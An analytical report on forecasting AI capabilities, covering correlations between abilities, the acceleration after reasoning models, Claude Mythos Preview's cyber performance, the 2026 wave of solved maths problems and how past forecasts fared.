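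A general factor could mean that models use a shared ability on many tasks. It could also mean that developers improve many abilities at once by using more compute, more text and better data, and by training models for the same popular benchmarks.

Two abilities can be strongly correlated across models just because both improve with compute. Suppose each ability grows by one unit with every tenfold increase in compute, and the two otherwise vary independently between models, with a standard deviation of half a unit. The models that Ruan and colleagues collected range over a factor of about 48,000 in compute. If models were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two abilities would be 0.88. Over a tenfold range, it would be 0.25.

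High correlations across models of very different sizes are therefore weak evidence of shared ability. A better test is to check whether, among models trained with similar compute, those that are unusually good at one task are also unusually good at others. An even better test is to change one model's training and measure what else changes. Such experiments have found broad transfer among some subjects and very little among others.

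Arda and colleagues compared 81 pretrained models with versions of them further trained to follow instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, estimated mastery rose by 0.126 on average for the skills that IFEval mainly tests. It fell in every model family for the skills that MuSR mainly tests, and hardly changed in most families for maths and science. They did not control how the models were trained, but the comparison suggests that developers can improve one area while leaving others unchanged.

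Their named skills also added little to ordinary scores. Controlling for each model's overall accuracy, the correlation between its estimated mastery of a skill and its results on new questions requiring that skill was 0.35. It was still 0.22 when they shuffled the questions between skills. Controlling for accuracy on each of 38 subtasks reduced the correlation to 0.02. General strength therefore explains a lot, and most of the rest seems to depend on the type of test.

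Both explanations probably hold to some degree. If tasks share an ability, their scores should keep rising together even when developers change their training, but links that come only from developers' habits may disappear. Reasoning models show how a new way of training can make forecasts less accurate. They first appear among the transcript study's target models in early 2025, and the method underestimated the maths ability of all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units, although it was accurate for the three non-reasoning models. On a question with a discrimination of 1, an error of 2.5 units could mean forecasting a 50% success rate when the true rate is 92%. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the squared error, so the problem was not only that the new transcripts were longer, but also that the relation between how a model worked and how able it was had changed.

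### Twenty abilities at once

Correlations also determine how many abilities are likely to appear together. If evaluators are watching for twenty dangerous abilities, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in the next model, they should expect two on average, whether or not the abilities are correlated.

If the abilities are independent, the chance that ten or more appear together is about 7 in a million. Suppose instead that all twenty depend on the same missing skill and on nothing else the model lacks, and that this skill has a 10% chance of appearing. Then there is a 90% chance that none of the abilities appears and a 10% chance that all twenty do.

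A weaker connection is enough to make a cluster likely. Suppose the shared skill again has a 10% chance of appearing, and each ability has a 55% chance of appearing with it and 5% without it. Each ability still has a 10% chance overall, since 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1.

| | Independent | Partly dependent | All on one skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of new abilities | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of none | 12% | 32% | 90% |
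| Chance of ten or more | 0.0007% | 7.5% | 10% |

Ten or more new abilities are about ten thousand times as likely to appear together if the abilities are partly dependent as if they are independent. Forecasting each ability separately, even accurately, would not show which is the case. If all the abilities depend on one skill, a developer that prepares for two new ones, the average number, would be badly unprepared in one release out of ten.

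Dependence also makes each test more informative. In the independent case, finding one of the abilities in a new model leaves the chance of any other at 10%. In the partly dependent case, it raises that chance to about 33%, and if all twenty depend on one skill, it makes the other nineteen certain. An evaluator who finds one ability should then test for the rest immediately. If someone can identify the shared skill and measure it directly, a single test may warn of the whole group.

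Published scores offer only rough clues to which abilities depend on which. Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills in which models that had mastered one had nearly always mastered the other, but not the reverse. For example, 52 of the 55 models that had mastered the probabilities of dice rolls had also mastered the divisibility of factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered divisibility had mastered dice rolls. Mastering divisibility might therefore be an early sign that a model will master dice rolls, though the pattern does not show that it needs the first skill to learn the second. Most of the links also depended on the cut-off used to define mastery. The researchers had 304 links after removing redundant ones, but only 29 direct links appeared at all three cut-offs they tried. Links also varied by model family, and when the researchers analysed five families separately,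 any two shared between 9% and 31% of their links.

### Tasks unlike any yet measured

All these methods need some earlier results on the task they predict. If every existing model lacks an ability, they all score zero on it, so forecasters have no variation to correlate with scores on other tasks.

One way round this is to estimate difficulty from a description of the task. SkillEval did so from the wording of questions, and worked well on familiar benchmarks but poorly on IFEval. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to predict GPT-4's and GPT-4o's benchmark scores from a description of each test, without its name or results. Over 2,290 results, the average error was about 15 percentage points, compared with 21 to 23 for always guessing the average score. The error was no larger for results published after GPT-5's training data ended,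 so the predictions probably didn't just reproduce memorized results. Seven doctoral students who attempted a sample of the same predictions were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on that sample.

GPT-5 was much better at judging which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder. That could help an evaluator decide which tests to build first. But an error of 15 points can be the difference between a model that almost never succeeds at a dangerous task and one that succeeds one time in six. The predicted models were also older, with strengths that were already well known, and Park and colleagues could describe each benchmark because somebody had already designed it. For a new kind of task and a model that nobody has trained yet, a forecaster would have to guess both the task's difficulty and the model's ability, with no earlier results to show whether the two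 can be measured on the same scale.

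## What the record of frontier models shows

Developers have released well over a hundred language models since GPT-4 in March 2023, enough to check whether the best ones improved steadily or in jumps. Outsiders can track progress by date but mostly not by scale, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use. A jump over time may mean that models gained an ability suddenly, or that a developer trained a much larger model in one step or changed its training method.

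### Faster progress since the first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers use RL to train such models to work through a problem at length before they answer. To find out whether progress sped up around that time, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.
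- The time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. This is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The analysis used its logarithm.
- An index of mathematical ability, built from several benchmarks.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data.

The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend at a date estimated from the data, and one was a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five could accelerate smoothly, and the steepest of them reached infinity at a finite date. The analysts fitted each curve to the earliest results and predicted the later ones, then repeated this as they added each new result. They ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.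 They also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

Progress accelerated on the first three measures. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The test also doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the change, because nobody can fit a line for reasoning models until some exist.

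The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the acceleration of METR's time horizon to October 2024. Within a few months, developers used more RL, gave models more computation at the time of use and had them write out their reasoning, so we can't tell from the trend lines how much each contributed.

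*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, raises the more basic objection that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. A change in how they design them could therefore alter the trend in both the index and the time horizon, in which case agreement between the two measures would not confirm either one.

Comparing two models that share pretraining avoids much of this problem, because their pretraining scale is identical and the benchmarks come from the same period. Epoch AI gives index scores for several such pairs.

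| Developer | Standard version | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 133.1 | R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Instruct, 235 billion parameters: 139.0 | Qwen3 Thinking, same size: 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 136.2 | 1.0 |

In the first two pairs, the difference exceeds the margins of error and equals about a year's progress at the earlier pace. Part of the acceleration therefore came from a change of training method, which produced a jump over time with no increase in pretraining scale. The Google pair suggests that the gain depended on how the developer made the change.

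The gain was also uneven across tasks. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, showing no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on that kind of work. Most tasks in the other three measures are in maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. If practice on those tasks had improved everything equally, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated too. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a moderate acceleration could have gone undetected.

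### What a forecaster in mid-2024 would have missed

As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that ratio, a gain of 6 points a year would make the time horizon a little over twice as long each year, and a gain of 14 points would make it about seven times as long.

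By the end of June 2024, five models had set records since March 2023, from GPT-4 at 126.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0. A forecast made then by extending a straight line through them, which rises by only 2.3 points a year, would have given a score of 133 for 9 June 2026. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models gives a higher score, 144, because it includes models released up to February 2025. The actual record on that date was 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's line does not reach that score until 2029.

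The first reasoning models would not have surprised this forecaster much. The more generous line predicts a score of 132.6 for the day OpenAI released o1-mini, with a 90% range of 127.3 to 137.7, and o1-mini scored 136.6. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, 3.5 points above the top of the range for that date. That was a discontinuity over calendar time, and it came three months after the new training method became public.

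When o1-mini appeared, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. By June 2026 the gap was 18 points. About three quarters of the forecaster's error would therefore have come from the faster rate of progress, and the rest from the initial jump.

A steady increase in scale can't easily explain the faster rate. Raising the slope from 6 points to 14 would have required training compute to grow about 40-fold a year instead of fivefold, if each tenfold increase in compute added as much to the index as before. RL compute may have grown that fast for a while, since it rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. But it started from a small base, and developers can't keep multiplying it at that rate once it makes up a large share of total training compute.

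Since the change, forecasting the index has been easy. All thirteen record-setting reasoning models are within 2.2 points of the new line, or about two months' progress. A line fitted only to the nine released before 2026 gives 160.7 for the day Anthropic released Fable 5, less than two points below the model's actual score. This check uses current index values, which Epoch AI recalculates as new results arrive, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different numbers.

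By 1 September, the line had risen to 165 and no model had beaten Fable 5, but the shortfall was within the normal range. The line gives a forecast of 168.0 for a record-setting model on 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index that month. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation switched to a new statistical method on 4 November, so scores published since then are not strictly comparable with this forecast.

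A steadily rising index can hide abrupt changes on particular tasks, just as a smoothly falling loss can. The index averages dozens of benchmarks, and the top score passes between several developers whose scores jump at different times. The other cases below concern narrower abilities.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

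Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch index. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones (see *Epoch AI*). Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index. Anthropic also compared the slopes of the recent and earlier trends, and gave a range of ratios instead of a single figure.

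A wide range should be expected when a single model at the end of the data determines the new slope. Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year and a new model scores 4 points above it. The new slope then depends on when the trend is assumed to have changed. It is 22 points a year, or 1.6 times the old slope, if the change came six months before the model's release, and 38 points a year, or 2.7 times the old slope, if it came two months before.

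It takes later models to tell whether a new trend has begun. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and fell back near the earlier trend line on the internal index. On public scores, too, the Opus models seem to have improved at about the usual rate. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 was 4.3 points below the trend for record-setting models, Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below, and Opus 4.7 was 3.9 points below.

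In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Mythos did not break the trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. On this view, capabilities jumped relative to calendar time but stayed on the existing trend with scale. This is plausible, but testing it would require knowing the sizes and training compute of both the Opus and Mythos models.

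Mythos Preview was more unusual at security work than its general scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploit development, which means making use of a known flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

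The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger than GPT-5.5. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally capable, often because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with a version of Mythos Preview saved partway through development, which was about as good. Several of the older benchmarks also did not show the difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

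The gap was clear on harder tests. CyScenarioBench, for example, measures how often a model completes a long simulated operation. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7%. Opus 4.8 came out seven weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, so a chart of Anthropic's releases by date would show the ability jumping and then partly falling back.

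The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security. The institute had not yet tested models against simulated networks with active defences. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reprinted by OODA Loop, the institute called the model a step up in cyber performance, which was already improving rapidly.

Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A comparison with any one of those models is weak evidence on its own. If two models had the same true success rate and made ten attempts each, with three successes between them, a given model would have all three about one time in ten. The institute also records how many steps of the exercise each model completes, so forecasters can follow a more gradual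 measure before any model completes the whole exercise.

In exploit development, then, Mythos Preview was a discontinuity over calendar time, though perhaps a modest one. Allowing for the trend's margin of error, it was at least three months ahead of the trend, and possibly not much more. Other developers soon reached the same level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a maximum score of 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview made its largest gains.

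The evidence of a jump is much weaker for finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from better models rather than more searching. Earlier models may have been able to find many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already examined.

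### Transfer or targeted training?

Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities. If so, this is the most important case of transfer on record, because general training in programming and reasoning would have produced an ability so dangerous that Anthropic withheld the model. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects instead that the abilities came from targeted reinforcement learning.

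Both accounts could be partly right, since a developer can train a model on tasks close to security without making hacking the goal. For example, debugging a large program involves finding the input that makes it fail. The more similar such tasks are to hacking, the more training on them counts as practice for hacking rather than transfer to it. Anthropic's denial does not establish how similar the tasks were.

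The public scores slightly support Millidge's view. Claude Fable 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview and belongs to the same class of models, was only half a point above the general trend on Epoch AI's index, or about two weeks' progress. If a broad improvement explained the seven-month lead in exploit development, we would expect a higher general score. But an all-or-nothing task can magnify a modest improvement in shared skills. If an exercise has five independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 60% to 80% raises the completion rate from 8% to 33%. Mythos Preview could have gained its lead this way without any security training.

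Comparing the model's early and April versions narrows down when the ability improved, but doesn't explain why. The later stages of training probably included a lot of RL, which could have been on security tasks or ordinary programming.

Anthropic could test whether the ability came from transfer or targeted training by training two copies of the early version with equal compute. One would train on the full set of RL tasks, and the other on the same set with every security-related task replaced by general programming. If both copies became about equally good at exploit development, the ability came from transfer. If only the first became good at it, the ability came from targeted training. An intermediate result would show how much each contributed. Running the experiment on smaller models would be cheaper, but they might lack other skills that the ability needs.

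Short of that, Anthropic could publish the share of RL tasks that involved security and the model's scores after each stage of training. Outsiders could compare exploit development with general programming ability across many models. A model that gained both in the same proportion as others would look like a case of transfer, while one much better at exploits than its programming scores implied would look like the product of targeted training.

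The answer matters for forecasting the next such ability. A developer that uses targeted training knows in advance which abilities to test for, even if nobody else does, but an ability that arises through transfer could surprise even the developer.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

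This is a large change in thirteen months, but ordinary progress on the parts of a project could produce it, because one bad mistake can make the whole project unacceptable. If every project consisted of ten independent steps that all had to succeed, a success rate of about 69% per step would produce an overall score of 2.5%, and about 92% per step would produce 41.3%. Real projects are less uniform.

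Two results are too few to tell a jump from a steady climb. If the models' underlying ability had grown at a constant rate along the usual S-shaped curve, the best score would have been about 12% halfway through the period. Scores from the models that set records in between would test this. Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2 roughly doubled the success rate of two other recent models, and some of the rise between 2025 and 2026 may have come with one release.

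A steep but continuous rise seems the most likely explanation, and new training methods contributed to it. Developers have increasingly used RL to train models to work as agents, so there is no reason to attribute the improvement to scale alone. The improvement also doesn't mean that the best models can now replace staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

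### The solved mathematical problems of 2026

The clearest break in any public record came in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. The new rate is at least 68 times the old average. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

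OpenAI published the largest batch of results on 6 October, with full or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were complete solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Most were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through many possibilities.

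Hardly anyone seems to have expected this. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, written before the wave, described AI as "nowhere near" solving major open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the October results "complete science fiction".

Yet the models' test scores had been rising quickly for months. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Tier 4 scores of less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5. OpenAI later reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

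Part of that rise was Anthropic catching up, because Opus 4.5 was behind the frontier when it came out. It scored 150.0 on the general index, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5. Anthropic gained those 12.5 points in under seven months, but the best models from all developers would take almost eleven months at the current trend. The newer FrontierMath scores are also for a second version of Tier 4, so they may not be exactly comparable with the older ones. Even so, scores on the benchmark rose steeply before the main wave of solved problems.

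Steady improvement can also make the number of solved problems rise sharply when success is rare at first. Suppose a developer gives each new model the same 4,000 equally difficult problems, and each model's ability is one unit higher than the last on the scale used in item response theory. If the first model solves 27, the next three will solve about 72, 190 and 477. Each model solves more than two and a half times as many problems as the one before, although ability grows at a constant rate.

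The timing of publication made the record look even more abrupt. OpenAI tried 4,000 problems and released the results together, so results that might have appeared in separate papers over months were announced in one day. Each result took about three hours of computation on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, trying all the problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. When attempts are that cheap, the number of solved problems depends on how many a developer decides to try as well as on how good the model is.

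Success rates also depend heavily on which problems the developer chooses. OpenAI reported a 45% rate in an earlier announcement, compared with 9% for the October set. The pace at which human mathematicians solve problems is no better as a baseline for a model's ability. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list.

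The number of solved problems therefore jumped in a short time, while the models' mathematical ability probably rose steeply but continuously. The shift to RL contributed, because RL works well where a computer can check the answer. We don't know how much came from scale. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to large bets on pretraining, RL and alignment, so several things changed between its models at once. A forecaster following FrontierMath would have had good reason to expect rapid progress in 2026, but would have struggled to predict which open problems the models would solve, or that they would solve so many.

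Transfer may be one reason. In his reaction for Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Roman Sauer described borrowing a technique from the study of how systems evolve over time for a paper on the geometry of curved spaces. The paper and a later extension of it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two other problems, which he called "so different, they could not be farther apart". Nobody could have told from previous attempts at either problem that the missing idea had already been published in another field.

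## How past forecasts fared and what limits the data behind them

Since 2021, people have published forecasts of what AI systems will score on tests by specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check the results. At first, forecasters expected far too little progress. More recently, their forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others, and they have predicted broad averages better than individual tasks. Statistical models might improve on human judgement, but they need data on both training compute and ability, which is public for few frontier AI models.

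### Maths and exam scores, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
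|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to mislead) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The record score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, passed 50% on the day the first forecasts came due. If Google had published a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast for that date would have been too high instead of too low. When one release can move a record that far, the accuracy of a forecast for a particular date depends heavily on luck.

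The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose software had no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would exceed 50.3% even in 2026.

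In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and he scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH record reached 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the MMLU record was somewhat above it. For MATH, he had listed the likely sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add. Most of them contributed, though he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

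Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU again. Over the two years, three of their four 90% ranges for MATH and MMLU did not contain the result. If the ranges were well calibrated and the results independent, that would happen about 0.4% of the time. But the results were not independent, because the same progress in language models raised both scores.

### Experts and superforecasters

A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes became known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

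| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress in all four cases. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they do not seem to underestimate technology in general. The four AI misses are closely related, since two concern maths and all four depend on general progress in language models, so they are better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones.

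Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. But many of those questions were about quantities that change slowly, and the same rule would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark in June 2022.

The institute also runs a continuing panel of 339 experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November 2026. The median expert had considered such a result more likely than not, but few on the panel can have expected it within about a year.

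### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about how they expected AI to progress over the following year. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
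|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

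These forecasts were much better than the earlier ones and did not consistently err in one direction on the benchmarks. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. The average of the four forecasts was only 6.5 points from the average outcome, because the overestimate on SWE-bench partly cancels the underestimates elsewhere.

Good timing also helped survey respondents. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after the announcement already knew about more than half of the year's eventual gain.

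Some forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. That month, tdko (2025) noted in a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* that the best score was about 75%. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who finished third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark but had expected revenue of only about $17 billion.

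### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was just under five hours, Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range from 15 to about 40 hours. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

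Her first forecast was probably too low and the revised one may be too high. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that by November the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that pace would give a little over 50 hours by the end of December. But METR had added longer tasks by then, so the new figure does not measure quite the same thing as the old one.

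The expert panel also underestimated progress. When its survey opened on 20 April, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic had announced that model a month earlier, so part of the jump in the record reflects when METR published the figure.

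Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was more accurate. She predicted that the record score would rise from 154 to 169 over the year. At a steady pace, it would have reached about 160 on 9 June and 164 on 1 September. The actual record was 162.5 on both dates, so her forecast was within about two months' progress each time. A change to the index in November will make her end-of-year forecast hard to score.

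She also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, five that she considered about 80% likely by the end of 2026 and five about 20% likely. In August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she judged that progress was well ahead of her forecasts in maths, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and practical organisation. AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the maths olympiad, but she knew of none that had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Even if she had predicted the average pace quite well, she might still have been surprised by what AI could do in maths.

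A general measure is easier to forecast only while developers train models in much the same way, and their training methods changed with the first reasoning models.

A simple trend worked well for ForecastBench, where AI systems and people predict the same future events. Its Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. AI scores were improving by 0.016 a year, fast enough to close the gap in about fifteen months. The institute therefore predicted parity in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

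Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later concluded that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. The median superforecaster had been more cautious, expecting AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

### What METR's time horizon measures

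METR hires skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives a model several attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, a determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function used in item response theory. For example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures determine the curve, which implies that the model would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

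Human working time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks taking people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so steady progress in ability would produce a sudden rise in the time horizon.

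The estimates also become very uncertain for the best models. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy." The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress.

To establish an upper limit, METR needs some tasks that a model can't do, and it was running out of them. It considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and had not published figures for some leading models released in 2026. Results near the limit also depend more on how analysts process them. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

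A change to the test can change the apparent speed of progress. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for horizons of 131 days on the new set, compared with 165 on the old. Estimated growth is therefore 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

That difference affected other forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for automating software engineering at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the new version of the test. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group has since given most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, although this is harder to measure.

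Longer tasks may not solve the problem. Cotra points out that a month-long software project often consists of shorter tasks that several people or copies of a model could do in parallel. If so, once models can reliably do the shorter tasks, their time horizon could rise very quickly without any new ability.

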